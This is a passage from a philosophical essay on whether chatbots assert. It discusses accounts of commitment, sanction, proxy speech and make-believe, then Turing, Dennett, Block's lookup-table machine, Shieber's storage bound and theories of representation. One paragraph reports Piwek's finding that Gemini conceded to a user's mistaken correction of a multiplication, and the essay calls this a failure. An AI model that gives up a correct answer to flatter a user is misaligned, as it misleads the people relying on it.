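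Another tradition defines assertion by what the speaker takes on. Peirce compared it to signing a contract, which exposes the speaker to penalties if the claim is false. Marsili (2024), in *The definition of assertion*, argues that this commitment has two parts, which people often confuse. An asserter is *accountable*, so other people may criticise the asserter if the claim is false, usually at some cost to the asserter's reputation. An asserter also has *discursive responsibility*, a duty to show that the claim is true when someone legitimately challenges it, or else to take it back. (Duties of this kind are central to Robert Brandom's philosophy of language.)

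Marsili uses challenges to tell assertions from guesses. Suppose a doctor says, "Zinc lozenges shorten colds, at a guess." The patient can reasonably ask what makes the doctor think so. But if the patient asks, "Do you really know that?", the doctor can simply say no. A doctor who had flatly stated that the lozenges work couldn't say no so easily.

Some assertions don't invite this question either. If I say "I am uttering a sentence", it would be silly to ask whether that is true, because I have just shown that it is. Marsili calls this challenge *redundant*. Asking whether "Eat the damn cake!" is true is *illegitimate*, since the speaker had no duty to defend a claim. Only an illegitimate challenge is a sign that the speaker hasn't asserted anything. He also thinks that commitment isn't enough for assertion, because the speaker must explicitly present the content as true. For example, a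 traveller who takes the green channel at customs is committed to having nothing to declare, but hasn't explicitly said so.

It seems natural to ask a chatbot "Is that true?", and it will usually answer with reasons or a retraction. Chatbots therefore look better on Marsili's second component than on accountability. But a habit of responding to challenges isn't a duty to respond. A parrot trained to squawk "Because I looked it up!" whenever someone questioned it would still owe nobody an explanation. A forum post called *LLM-generated text is not testimony* makes a similar demand from the reader's side. It holds that someone who publicly asserts a claim should stake some reputation on it, and it's not clear what a chatbot would be staking.

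### Respect between speakers

Almotahari thinks the missing ingredient is partly moral. In the best cases, people pass on knowledge by cooperating. A good teacher takes account of what a pupil is trying to find out and tries to get it right for them. Almotahari calls this disposition *discursive respect*, adapting Stephen Darwall's account of respect as giving something its proper weight when deciding what to do. Respect in this sense need not involve admiration or morality, as when a boxer respects an opponent's left hook.

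In a joint activity, though, one person's respect calls for respect in return. If the teacher takes trouble over the pupil's question and the pupil makes no effort to cooperate, the pupil is taking advantage of the teacher. Almotahari holds that we owe language models no respect of this kind. If they had discursive respect for us, we would owe it to them, so they don't have it. But asserting requires being able to share knowledge as people do when assertion goes well, and this requires being able to cooperate, so current language models can't assert.

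Liars are not a counterexample, because they *could* have cooperated. The link between having respect and being owed it is weaker. Imagine a system that reliably works out what a user wants to know and adjusts its answers accordingly, but has no feelings and nothing to lose. If this is enough for discursive respect, it is doubtful that wasting the system's time would wrong it. Otherwise, discursive respect includes more than the disposition Almotahari describes, and the argument depends mostly on that extra part.

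Almotahari would say that something can't play the same role as respect unless it also creates a claim to be respected. That may be a good reason to deny that chatbots share knowledge the way a conscientious teacher does. But a pupil could still learn the capital of Chad from either, and Almotahari allows that language models might inform us more the way reliable clocks do.

### The thermometer with a feedback button

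In *AI assertion*, Butlin and Viebahn (2025) defend one of the most detailed accounts of what chatbots lack. They say an asserter must produce outputs with a *descriptive function*, and the people it deals with must be able to *sanction* it.

A base model's outputs don't have a descriptive function, because its training only favours probable text. If the prompt looks like the exam paper of a pupil who knows no geography, a model that adds another wrong answer is working as trained. In some post-training, developers train a model to give correct answers, or answers supported by reliable sources, so a wrong answer about Chad becomes a failure. Butlin and Viebahn think the outputs of such a model may have the function of describing the world.

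They think that sanctioning a speaker involves more than complaining about it. It requires that:

- people keep track of the speaker's credibility;
- the speaker is sensitive to their doing so; and
- losing credibility is bad for the speaker.

People keep track of how reliable different chatbots are. Some chatbots may also be sensitive to this, since human ratings shape their behaviour during post-training. To show why these two features are not enough for assertion, Butlin and Viebahn describe a thermometer with a button for reporting inaccurate readings. After a certain number of presses, the thermometer cleans and recalibrates itself. It responds to its loss of credibility, but hardly anyone would say that it makes assertions or that pressing the button punishes it.

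According to Butlin and Viebahn, the chatbots LaMDA, from Google, and Sparrow, from DeepMind, have nothing to lose, just like the thermometer. Users can rate their answers badly and developers can use the ratings to change the systems, but this isn't bad for the systems because they have no interests. To have interests, they would probably need to be conscious or to care about something in themselves or their surroundings.

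This requirement explains a difference between the teacher and a chatbot. A teacher who tells the class the wrong capital may feel foolish and find that pupils stop listening. Butlin and Viebahn require only that a speaker be the kind of thing people can sanction, so a dying man can assert who killed him even if he doesn't care what anyone thinks of him afterwards.

Their example is less convincing as evidence that interests are what matters. As Williams and Bayne point out, the thermometer also can't defend its readings, explain them, or switch from making claims to asking questions or telling stories. They think that if it had all these abilities and a good understanding of weather, but still no interests, the intuition that it isn't even on the way to asserting would weaken. That seems plausible, and if so, the original intuition came partly from the thermometer's other limitations.

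It is also unclear how much a system has to care. An AI agent that arranges deliveries might need suppliers to believe its messages, and would do worse at its task if they stopped. One could say that the agent cares about the deliveries and that losing credibility is bad for it, or that the loss is bad only for the company whose parcels are late. I find the second description more natural for current systems, but it depends on a view about what interests are, which Butlin and Viebahn don't fully explain.

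### Reasons to think that chatbots assert

Williams and Bayne think what they call the Thesis of Chatbot Assertion deserves more than a quick dismissal. Like Butlin and Viebahn, they begin with function. People keep using chatbots partly because the answers are informative often enough, which helps explain why chatbots continue to exist. On several orthodox accounts, assertions aim at truth or have the function of giving hearers true beliefs, so chatbots' answers at least resemble assertions in this way.

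Chatbots also seem to do different things with the same words. If a user asks for a short story in which Istanbul is the capital of Turkey, few people will call that sentence an error in the story. In reply to a geography question, the same sentence is a mistake. This is naturally described as a difference in force. The chatbot's behaviour also differs between the two cases, which is a reply to a sceptic who says that the difference lies in what the users wanted. If asked whether the sentence is true, the chatbot will probably explain in the first case that it was writing fiction and in the second that it made an error.

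Chatbots do much of what we expect asserters to do after the first sentence, such as explaining it and withdrawing it under pressure. Williams and Bayne say this gives chatbots a much better initial claim to being asserters than clocks or recorded messages have, but they don't conclude that chatbots are asserters.

Someone who accepts this case could try to change the theory of assertion to fit. In *Making AI Intelligible* (2024), Cappelen and Dever sort existing theories by whether they define assertion through its norms, effects, causes or commitments. They suggest abstracting away from the human features of these theories until we find a notion of assertion, or saying, that can apply to machines. Williams and Bayne doubt that this will succeed, because its supporters would have to produce the more abstract theory and show that it is better than the ones we have. Otherwise, they might just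 remove from the theory whatever chatbots lack and then conclude that chatbots assert.

### Speaking for somebody else

Philip Nickel proposed in 2013 that responsibility for a machine's speech lies with people or companies, "or with nobody at all". He compares the machine to an eight-year-old girl whose father sends her to buy flour. She speaks to the shopkeeper, but the request is her father's. On this *proxy* view, a chatbot's words can count as a real assertion even if the machine has no beliefs and nothing to lose.

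A father who sends his daughter to ask for something knows what the request is, but when a chatbot answers a question, usually nobody at the company has seen the answer or decided to give it. Mitchell Green and Jan Michel discuss a case closer to the father's, in which a police department uses an AI system to issue traffic fines and endorses its outputs in advance. But a company that warns its users to check every answer hasn't endorsed the answers in this way.

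Butlin and Viebahn raise a problem even for cases like the police department. Someone who reads out another person's statement only passes it on, and if a chatbot does no more than this, it is no different from a talking clock. A spokesperson with some freedom to choose the message does more, but Butlin and Viebahn think such a person makes assertions about what the employer believes, and people can blame the spokesperson for getting those beliefs wrong. Treating chatbots as spokespeople therefore leaves open whether they can assert.

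Löhr (2025), in *Chatbots and Speech Act Responsibility Gaps*, argues that the proxy view also leaves no one responsible for many utterances. He imagines Alexa 2.0, an assistant that adapts to its owner over months of use. If the owner orders chocolate through it and receives socks, Amazon owes an apology. But if the assistant wrongly says that the sun is shining, Löhr doesn't think the owner can hold Amazon responsible for the claim. Amazon sold a product that makes mistakes as it learns, and no engineer chose or could have predicted that sentence.

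Löhr thinks this differs from the familiar puzzle about who is to blame when a self-driving car kills someone. The whole community can demand an answer for a death, but an assertion normally creates a duty to a particular person. Someone who tells a friend that a bank opens on Sundays owes it to that friend, not to everybody, to be right and to have grounds for the claim. The chatbot seems incapable of owing anything, and the company doesn't seem to have this duty either. Löhr calls the result a *speech act responsibility gap*.

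Löhr may be too quick to excuse the company. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger who had relied on its website chatbot's incorrect account of bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. A newspaper can likewise owe its readers a correction for a mistake that no editor noticed. Löhr could reply that these are duties to compensate or to correct, and that the passenger still had no speaker who could explain why the answer was wrong. That is true, but the lack of a speaker is a gap only if somebody asserted the answer, which is why no one looks for a speaker when a thermometer is wrong.

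Löhr sees this as a dilemma. Either chatbots don't really speak, and then he thinks we have no language for describing what they do, or we should broaden our notion of responsibility to cover some chatbots. He prefers to broaden it. But if a chatbot can't be harmed or make amends, it is hard to see what holding it responsible would achieve for the owner, beyond a better answer next time. There may also be a way to describe chatbots without supposing that they speak.

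### Make-believe

Mallory thinks we already talk this way about fiction. When an actor pulls a dagger in *Julius Caesar*, the audience is meant to imagine that Brutus has a real one. A banana would do as well if everyone played along, whatever the farmer who grew it intended. Mallory holds that a chatbot's text is a prop of this kind, and that the chatbot is a character in a game of make-believe. The chatbot tells us things within the game, but nobody is literally telling us anything.

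Mallory's main example is ELIZA, a program that Joseph Weizenbaum wrote in the 1960s to parody a psychotherapist by turning users' remarks into questions. Weizenbaum's secretary, who had watched him work on it for months, asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it. Weizenbaum concluded that even brief contact with a simple program could cause delusional thinking. Mallory finds it more likely that she was like someone who cries at a play without believing it is real. If she had believed that the program was a person, she might have worried about switching it off at night. She may just not have wanted a colleague to watch her type about her private life.

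People can also learn from make-believe. We can use the fact that Italy looks like a boot to explain where Crotone is. Mallory thinks a pocket calculator works similarly, in that its user treats it as answering a question, and the answer is useful because the marks on the screen reliably match the correct sums. If someone reports that Siri says the film starts at eight, the report is literally false, but listeners understand it as a claim about the film.

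Mallory thinks that chatbots' sentences are literally meaningless, but the make-believe account of assertion doesn't depend on this. Someone who agrees with Stone and Stojnić could say that the sentences mean what they seem to mean, and that users only pretend that someone is asserting them.

One difficulty is that not everyone is pretending. Mallory accepts that a person who argues with a bot online without knowing it is a bot isn't playing a game, and he can treat this person as mistaken. But many users are somewhere in between. They know they are using a program, believe what it prints, and have never considered whether anyone is telling them so. We could call their attitude make-believe, though it looks rather different from pretending that a banana is a dagger.

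Williams and Bayne raise a different objection. They think that simple and advanced systems really differ in what they can do, and that an account of machine speech should reflect this. On Mallory's account, a modern chatbot is no closer to really speaking than a calculator is. It is just a more convincing prop, as characters in recent computer games are more lifelike than Pac-Man without being more real. Mallory admits that this may look like a flaw. A fictionalist could accept that the systems differ in ability and still deny that the difference has anything to do with asserting. But then the fictionalist needs some other account of what assertion requires, and it will probably be one of the disputed ones above.

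### Partial assertion, or several kinds

Williams and Bayne propose that chatbots are proto-asserters. Few abilities have sharp boundaries. A child who manages a few unsteady steps is neither quite a walker nor a non-walker, and Williams and Bayne think children learn to assert in the same gradual way. A toddler who says "dino!" at a picture of a rhinoceros may have a confused idea of dinosaurs, but can learn from a parent who explains the mistake.

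They use this idea to reinterpret the objections to chatbot assertion. A chatbot may partly understand its words, have states somewhat like beliefs, and respond to correction to some degree. It falls short of an adult on each point, but they don't think this shows that it isn't asserting at all. They also don't claim that chatbots and toddlers fall short in the same ways. A chatbot probably comes closer to following the norms of assertion, while a toddler, unlike a chatbot, clearly has interests.

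Green and Michel reject the idea of partial speech acts. Asserting, promising and betting are, in their words, "qualitative rather than quantitative notions". Half-promising to mow someone's lawn is somewhat odd. But the analogy with children seems strongest here, because a three-year-old who promises to share a toy understands only part of what a promise involves, so it is less odd to say that the child has only partly promised.

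It is weaker in another respect, because "proto-" suggests an early stage. We call a toddler's steps a beginning partly because toddlers usually go on to walk, but we have no similar reason to expect chatbots to acquire interests as they become more accurate. If assertion requires being open to sanction, a system could improve in every other way without getting any closer to asserting. Williams and Bayne treat openness to sanction as one characteristic feature among many, but they don't say how much each feature counts.

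In *Rethinking Assertion in the Age of AI*, Marsili suggests that we don't have to choose. He reviews several conceptions of assertion and argues that machines' utterances satisfy them to different degrees. This would explain why people feel that chatbots assert in one sense and not in another. Whereas Williams and Bayne describe a single capacity that chatbots partly have, Marsili allows that "assertion" can mean several things, and a chatbot could fully satisfy one meaning and not another at all.

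This seems more accurate than a single scale, though it doesn't tell us which sense we should care about. That probably depends on why we are asking. A patient deciding whether to take zinc lozenges on a chatbot's advice mainly needs to know how reliably it answers such questions. If the advice is wrong and the patient becomes ill, whether someone is answerable for it matters much more, and even a chatbot with a good record could leave the patient with nobody to hold to account.

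## The view that good enough imitation is the real thing

On a more generous view, a system that can do whatever a competent speaker does with a sentence, in any conversation, is a competent speaker. It doesn't need interests, or a company behind it, to say something. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, explains the appeal of this view with two schoolboys. Peter can fake an illness to stay at home, because an illness has a hidden cause and he can cough without having it. But if Pietro has been chatting in perfect Italian for an hour, it would be silly to say he is only faking fluency to win a scholarship. People who hold the generous view think thought and understanding are like fluency in Italian, while their opponents think they are more like an illness, because the outward signs can be present without them.

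### Descartes and Turing

In 1637 Descartes could imagine a machine that asked what you wanted if you touched it in one place and cried out in pain if you touched it in another. But he thought real conversation was beyond any machine. Part of his argument was that human reason is a "universal instrument" that works in every kind of situation, while a machine needs a separate arrangement of parts for each action and could not in practice have enough of them. The weak point is the assumption about separate parts, since a pocket calculator does not have one for each sum it can do.

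Alan Turing proposed a conversational test for machines in "Computing Machinery and Intelligence" (1950). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test*, he thought the question whether machines can think was "too meaningless" to deserve discussion, and asked instead whether a computer could do well in an imitation game. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* describes the original game, in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a man and a woman and tries to find out which is the man, while the man tries to mislead the interrogator. Turing then replaced the man with a machine. He meant success to count in favour of the machine, but didn't think failure should count against it, since a machine might think in a very unhuman way.

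Turing pointed out that examiners already use a version of the imitation game when they question students aloud to find out whether they understand something or have learned it "parrot fashion". He imagined a machine that has written a sonnet beginning "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day". The examiner asks whether "a winter's day" would do as well, and the machine replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. The opening line is Shakespeare's, so anyone could have copied it. The answer to the follow-up question would have been much harder to copy in 1950, though it is easier now that Turing's article is widely available online.

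Turing predicted that by the end of the twentieth century an average interrogator would have no more than a 70 per cent chance of identifying the machine after five minutes. Millière and Buckner report that language models now reliably pass short, controlled versions of his test. This is less impressive than it sounds, because people took ELIZA's simple tricks fairly seriously in the 1960s, and it would be odd for a machine's ability to think to depend on how gullible its judges are.

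### Dennett's quick probe

Daniel Dennett defended a more demanding version of the test in "Can Machines Think?" (1985). He treated conversation as a quick probe, a small sample of behaviour that nothing could get right without being able to do many other intelligent things. In one of his examples, a committee refuses a group a parade permit because "they advocated violence". A reader needs to know something about parades, committees and politics to see that "they" refers to the group, and that it would refer to the committee if "advocated" were replaced by "feared". A judge who can ask about anything can probe a huge body of knowledge with a few such questions, and Dennett defied anyone to improve on the test.

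He also explained how a probe can fail. Suppose we call a city great if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch professional athletes and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. A city that passes this test will nearly always have much else to offer. But if the officials of Great Falls, Montana, heard about the test, they could pass it by hiring some musicians, a few basketball players and a cook, and renting a cheap Rembrandt.

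The probe works only as long as there is no easier way to pass it. That was a reasonable assumption about conversation in 1985, when programmers had to write a program's replies or the rules for producing them. Language models train on text that includes puzzles like the one about the parade and discussions of the answers, so a correct answer to a well-known probe is now rather weak evidence. A question the judge invents in response to the last answer is much closer to what Dennett had in mind.

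### The parrot that says "That's red"

Robert Brandom's *Making It Explicit* (1994) gives an account of the competence that such questions are supposed to reveal. Suppose someone trains a parrot to squawk "That's red" whenever it sees something red. The parrot may be as reliable as a person who reports colours, but Brandom thinks it isn't reporting anything, because it doesn't understand what follows from the sentence or what supports it. A person who says "That's red" can work out that the thing is coloured and that it isn't green, and will accept "It's scarlet" as a good reason for saying so.

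On this account, the difference lies mostly in practical mastery rather than in an inner experience of redness that accompanies the words. Piwek (2024), in *Are conversational large language models speakers?*, describes the practice, which Brandom calls the game of giving and asking for reasons. Its rules are an asserter's familiar duties to stay consistent and to give reasons when challenged.

A chatbot that has learned only from text is almost the reverse of the parrot. It can explain that scarlet things are red and that red things are coloured, but it can't look at a tomato and say what colour it is. For Brandom, a word's content depends partly on the circumstances in which people properly apply it, so a speaker who can't recognise red things by sight lacks part of the usual mastery of "red". But blind people lack the same part, and they can still make perfectly good claims about colours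 by relying on others.

Piwek tried challenging two chatbots about the product of two large numbers. Google's Gemini always conceded that the user was right, even when the user clearly wasn't, while ChatGPT offered to recompute. Piwek considers neither response typical of a speaker who cares about contributing to the conversation. Gemini's behaviour is a failure by Brandom's standard, since people who know what supports an answer don't abandon it just because somebody objects. Offering to recompute seems a sensible reply to a challenge, so the complaint about ChatGPT has to be that it doesn't care how others assess it, which is a further requirement. (A few exchanges from 2024 also tell us little about current models.)

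Brandom's theory therefore supports the generous view only in part. He holds that commitments depend on players who keep track of their own and each other's commitments. Even if a chatbot made all the right moves, we would still have to decide whether to treat it as a player.

### The pupil who only pretends to read

One objection is that real competence must involve something happening inside the speaker that the imitator lacks. Ludwig Wittgenstein examined this idea in *Philosophical Investigations* (1953) using the example of reading aloud, by which he meant only turning print into the right sounds. A practised reader and a beginner may say the same word while looking at the same page. But the beginner has partly guessed it or knows the passage by heart, and the teacher says he is only pretending to read. We feel that something different must be happening in their minds, or at least in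 their brains.

Wittgenstein considers the suggestion that a conscious experience distinguishes reading from pretending to read, since people surely know which they are doing. Suppose a man memorizes a Russian sentence and recites it while looking at the printed words, to convince a friend that he can read Cyrillic. He knows he is pretending, and it may well feel like pretending. Now suppose a drug makes a fluent reader feel that she is reciting from memory while she correctly reads out a text she has never seen. It would be strange to say she isn't reading. So someone can read without the feeling of reading, and presumably can also have that feeling without reading.

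Wittgenstein also doubts that there is a first word a pupil really reads. A teacher who says "Now he can read" is describing how the pupil has begun to perform in general, and need not be referring to an event between two words. Wittgenstein says the mechanisms we imagine in the brain are only hypotheses to explain what we observe. We learned to distinguish readers from pretenders without knowing anything about such mechanisms.

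This is a good argument against identifying reading with a single inner event, but a weaker argument that it doesn't matter how someone produces the words. The man with the Russian sentence would have said the same thing if the page had been upside down or blank. That is why he isn't reading, and it is a fact about how he produces his words, even if no feeling goes with it. We would normally expose him by showing him another page. But what should we say about someone who had memorised a response to every page we could show him?

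### A machine that looks up its replies

Block's 1981 article *Psychologism and Behaviorism* describes such a machine. Block first strengthens the view he wants to refute, so that it defines intelligence, or at least conversational intelligence, as the *capacity* to respond sensibly to any sequence of remarks. He rejects defining it as passing one test, because a machine might pass by luck. He also rejects defining it as a disposition to answer sensibly, because an intelligent person may be paralysed or prefer to look stupid. He grants that someone could define "sensible" without assuming what is in dispute.

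His machine works as follows:

1. A large team of programmers considers every string of sentences that people could type one after another in an hour. There are finitely many.
2. They keep the strings that read as conversations in which every second sentence is a sensible reply. To make the replies convincing, they might write what Block's Aunt Bertha would say.
3. A judge types a sentence, A. The machine finds the stored strings that begin with A, picks one at random and prints its second sentence, B.
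4. The judge types C. The machine finds the strings that begin with A, B and C, picks one and prints its fourth sentence, and so on for an hour.

If the judge asks for the capital of Chad, the machine prints something like "N'Djamena, dear, why do you ask?" because a programmer wrote that reply in advance. Block also describes a version that stores a branching tree, with just one reply to each thing the judge might say at each point. Either machine can converse sensibly for an hour, but Block says it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it.

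McDermott (2013), in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*, points out that the table must also store timings. Aunt Bertha would need longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, and a judge who timed the replies would notice if the machine didn't. The judges also mustn't compare their conversations, or they might find that the machine always replies to the same remarks in the same way.

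Block denies that his argument counts against every machine that has programmers. If his machine makes a clever pun, he says, a particular programmer thought of that pun, whereas a machine that had learned general ways of solving problems would deserve the credit for its own solutions. He compares his machine to a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. Credit is only part of his explanation. He says the same machine would be just as unintelligent if it came about by a cosmic accident, without programmers, because its processing would be just as simple.

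McDermott questions whether a program that only looks up stored replies must lack a mind. Suppose that cognitive scientists wrote a program that modelled a human mind, and that we were willing to say it thought. An automatic procedure could transform this program, step by step, into a table of everything it would ever say in an hour. Programmers often replace a calculation with a stored result to make a program faster, and we don't usually say that this changes what the program does. McDermott concludes that the table might be an "optimized" version of an intelligent program, with the same mental states, and that we go wrong by looking only at the simple search procedure.

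This makes it harder to call the table trivial, but it's still not very plausible that looking up an entry is thinking. If someone works out the answer to every possible exam question on Sunday and reads one out on Monday, the thinking happened on Sunday. McDermott claims only that we can't rule out the table's intelligence, and he may be right, but Block's intuition still seems better.

Block's subject is intelligence, but his machine is also a useful case for assertion. "N'Djamena, dear" could have its ordinary content, inherited from the programmer who wrote it, and its truth would be no accident if the programmer checked. But no one tells the judge the answer during the conversation. The machine is much like a very large phrase book, which we can still learn from.

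### The size of the table

The table would be enormous. Block quotes an estimate of about 10³⁰ grammatical English sentences of 20 words, and makes the admittedly arbitrary assumption that 10¹⁵ of them make sense. For an hour's conversation of 100 such sentences, the table would then need 10¹⁵⁰⁰ strings.

Even half a minute of conversation is too much. Suppose a text generator has a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens. The number of different strings of 100 tokens, which is roughly 75 words, is

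50,000¹⁰⁰ ≈ 10⁴⁷⁰

Nearly all of these are gibberish, so it is fairer to count only plausible English. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory, estimated in 1951 that English carries about one bit of information per character. This means that a reader who has seen the text so far finds the next character, on average, about as hard to predict as the toss of a coin. A string of 100 tokens has about 400 characters, so the number of plausible strings is about

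2⁴⁰⁰ ≈ 10¹²⁰

By comparison, the observable universe contains roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms. Block's tree needs fewer entries, because it stores only one reply to each remark, so only the judge's remarks multiply the branches. If the judge types half of the 400 characters, the tree needs about 2²⁰⁰, or 10⁶⁰, branches, which is still far too many to store. This estimate also assumes that the judge sticks to ordinary English. The tree would need even more branches to reply sensibly to a judge who types a line of random letters.

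Block replies that one logically possible counterexample is enough to refute the view that intelligence is the capacity to converse sensibly, because that view is a claim about what intelligence consists in. He adds that a smaller machine might do as well as most people if it combined a limited table with tricks like ELIZA's, since real people get bored, misread questions and ramble.

### Shieber's bound

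Shieber agrees that the table is possible in principle. But he argues that a conversation can still show that a real machine isn't using one, if we accept a tiny chance of error and one weak assumption about physics.

The chance of error comes from testing a sample. Suppose that judges choose *k* conversations at random from all possible ones, and that a machine responds sensibly in more than three quarters of them. If it could really handle no more than half of all possible conversations, the probability of its doing so well would be less than

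e^(−k/16)

This probability is about 1 in 500 for 100 conversations and about 1 in 10²⁷ for 1,000. So a good result on the sample is strong evidence that the machine could also have handled a large share of the untried conversations.

The assumption about physics limits how many replies the machine can have stored. A table that covers conversations carrying *n* bits of information needs about 2ⁿ entries, so a machine that can store *S* bits runs out when

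n ≈ log₂ S

Shieber takes the largest *S* he can justify. He supposes that the whole accessible universe stores one bit in each of the smallest volumes that quantum theory allows, which gives about 10¹⁸⁴ bits, and rounds this up to 10²⁰⁰. The logarithm of *S* is then about 670 bits, which corresponds to 670 characters of English, or 140 words, or less than a minute of speech at a normal rate. Any machine that can handle longer conversations on any topic must be doing something other than looking up whole conversations.

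The result hardly depends on the physics. Other work in physics suggests a limit of about 10¹²⁰ bits, which reduces the length to about 400 characters. If the first estimate were too low by a factor of 10¹⁰⁰⁰, the table would still cover only about 800 words, or four minutes of speech. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test--Passing Memorizing Machines*, Shieber (2014) lowers the time limit from about 37 seconds to 27 by allowing for the time signals need to reach distant parts of the machine. A machine with a one-mile radius and a more realistic storage density of a terabit per cubic centimetre would last less than six seconds.

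The sampling step is less secure in actual tests because it requires conversations drawn evenly from all the possible ones, and real judges mostly ask the usual questions. A machine could do very well on those and fail on most others. Shieber notes a similar problem with demonstrations, which can look convincing if the questioner knows what the machine handles well and keeps to it.

### What a machine without the table must have learned

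Shieber's argument rules out one kind of machine, and he doesn't claim it proves that whatever passes is intelligent. Nor does it refute Block in principle. If a machine could match a person in every possible conversation without thinking, then thinking isn't the same as being able to converse, however unlikely such a machine is. But a test doesn't have to define what it tests for. McDermott reports that Copeland and Proudfoot read Turing as claiming only that machines that do well in the game *actually* think, and the size of the universe matters a great deal to that claim.

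The arithmetic shows that chatbots can't simply be looking up their replies. A model with a trillion 16-bit weights can store 1.6 × 10¹³ bits. The base-2 logarithm of this is about 44, so a model that was nothing but a table of conversations would run out after about 44 characters, or nine words. Chatbots converse sensibly for much longer than that. Millière and Buckner agree that language models aren't literally Block's machine. The models memorise some passages word for word, but their capacity to memorise is limited, and they produce text that isn't in their training data.

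A system that can't store every reply has to compress, which means finding regularities that let it work replies out. For example, a table of the products of all pairs of ten-digit numbers would have about 10²⁰ entries, but the multiplication method that children learn at school fits on a page and gives the same answers. McDermott mentions a proposal by Dowe and Hájek to require compression explicitly, so that a machine would have to pass the test with a program of reasonable size.

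However, a short method isn't always correct. The teacher who names each country's largest city is also compressing, because that rule is shorter than a list of capitals and often gives the right answer. And the regularities a language model finds may be in what people write rather than in the things they write about. People mention Sydney far more often than Canberra, so a system that answered with the city that most often appears near a country's name would probably say that Sydney is the capital of Australia. It would be right about Chad, so a judge who asked only about Chad would have no reason to suspect it. Millière and Buckner say the more sophisticated sceptics think language models do something like this, succeeding on questions similar to their training examples and failing when a small change in wording breaks the pattern.

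Regularities in text often match regularities in the world, because many people write about the world fairly accurately. A model that had learned which cities are capitals could use that to predict a great deal of text, including sentences about embassies, parliaments and ministries. So the pressure to compress may favour learning about the world, at least where the text is accurate and the same fact is useful in many places. But this is only a reason to expect such learning. Whether a particular model's inner states track capitals or only words depends on what makes a state about one thing rather than another.

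Block doubted that even efficient compression would be enough. He imagined a robot whose computer contains a description of your psychology and uses it to work out what you would say. The robot would give the same replies as you without needing an enormous table, but he suggested that it "simulates your thinking your thoughts without itself thinking those thoughts". According to Shieber, Block had come to think by 2002 that this claim went too far. It seems much harder to defend than his claim about the table, because the robot's computer would have to keep track of what you believe and what follows from it, and it is not obvious what that would leave out.

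## What makes an inner state right or wrong about the world

Suppose a language model answers questions about capitals using an inner state, a pattern of numbers inside the network, that is strongest when a country's largest city comes up. When the model wrongly gives Istanbul as the capital of Turkey, this state might misrepresent Istanbul as the capital. Or it might correctly represent Istanbul as the largest city, and the model uses it incorrectly. Or it might represent nothing, and only reflect how often people write "Turkey" and "Istanbul" close together. Whether anything inside the model is false depends on which of these explanations is right, and we can't tell which from a record of when the state occurs.

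### Smoke, flies and bees

Smoke is a sign of fire. If a passer-by sees smoke from a stage machine and shouts "There's a fire", the shout is false but the smoke isn't. Anything that represents the world must be able to misrepresent it, so a theory of representation has to explain what misrepresentation is.

Correlation doesn't explain what makes an inner state right or wrong. Millière and Buckner give the example of a frog with a neural state that flies usually cause but bees occasionally do. If the state represents whatever causes it, then it represents flies-or-bees, and the frog is right every time. Counting only the usual causes doesn't help much. If the frog moved to a pond with more bees than flies, its state would represent bees, and it would be making a mistake whenever it caught a fly.

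Distance is also a problem for correlation. The frog's state correlates more closely with the pattern of light on its eye than with any insect, because insects affect the state only through the eye. A language model receives text instead of light, so its states will normally correlate more closely with the words in the prompt than with anything in Chad. A theory based only on correlation would therefore probably imply that the model's states represent words.

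According to Millière and Buckner, most naturalistic theories therefore also require that the system use the information a state carries, and that the state have the *function* of carrying it. The state is wrong when it fails to do what it is supposed to do. These theories must still explain why the state is supposed to do this, without assuming that it already means something. One well-known answer appeals to successful action, and another to a history of selection.

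### Content as the condition for success

In "Facts and Propositions" (1927), the philosopher Frank Ramsey considered a chicken that has had unpleasant experiences with a certain kind of caterpillar and now avoids them. He suggested that we could call this behaviour a belief that the caterpillars are poisonous, because it is useful if and only if they are poisonous. J. T. Whyte developed the idea in "Success Semantics" (1990). On his account, a belief's truth condition is whatever guarantees that, when the belief combines with any desire to cause an action, the action will fulfil that desire.

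A diplomat who believes that N'Djamena is the capital of Chad will fly there if she wants to meet Chad's foreign minister, and will write "N'Djamena" if she wants to win a quiz. If the government had moved the capital last week and the minister hadn't left the old one yet, the flight might still work, but she would lose the quiz. Roughly speaking, the one condition under which the belief serves her well whatever she wants is that N'Djamena is the capital, so that is what she believes. The theory allows for error, because a belief is false when this condition doesn't hold.

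The standard objection is that a true belief rarely guarantees success. The diplomat's flight may be cancelled, or the minister may be ill. Whyte's defenders can reply that the diplomat acts on many beliefs at once and will succeed if they are all true. But Robert Brandom pointed out in "Unsuccessful Semantics" (1994) that people fail because of obstacles they have no beliefs about. We could credit everyone with a belief that nothing will get in the way, but it is hard to explain what that belief is about except by saying that the action will succeed.

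The theory also needs an account of what each desire is a desire for, since success means fulfilling desires. Whyte later proposed that a desire is, roughly, for whatever normally ends it and rewards the behaviour it caused. This may work for hunger, but it is less clear how it would apply to a wish that one's grandchildren will be happy, which may come true after one is dead.

Desires are the more serious difficulty for a language model. If we treat printing a token as the action and a low penalty in pretraining as success, then the condition that guarantees success is that "N'Djamena" comes next in the text, which is a fact about a document rather than about Chad. An AI agent that books flights is a better candidate, because we can check whether the passenger arrives where she wanted to go. But as with the agent that arranged deliveries, it is unclear whether the success is the agent's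 own.

### Content as what a state was selected for

Ruth Millikan's *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) instead defines a trait's function by its history, as what earlier traits of the same kind did that explains why the trait still exists. A trait can therefore have a function that it rarely performs. Sperm have the function of fertilising eggs, although nearly all of them fail.

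Millikan applies this to representations by asking what has to be true for the system that *uses* them to perform its own function in the usual way. Beavers slap the water with their tails when they sense danger, and other beavers dive. Diving wastes time unless danger is near, so it has helped beavers survive only because danger was sometimes near. The slap therefore means danger, even if most slaps are false alarms. Correlation is the wrong test here, because the slap might correlate better with falling branches than with wolves.

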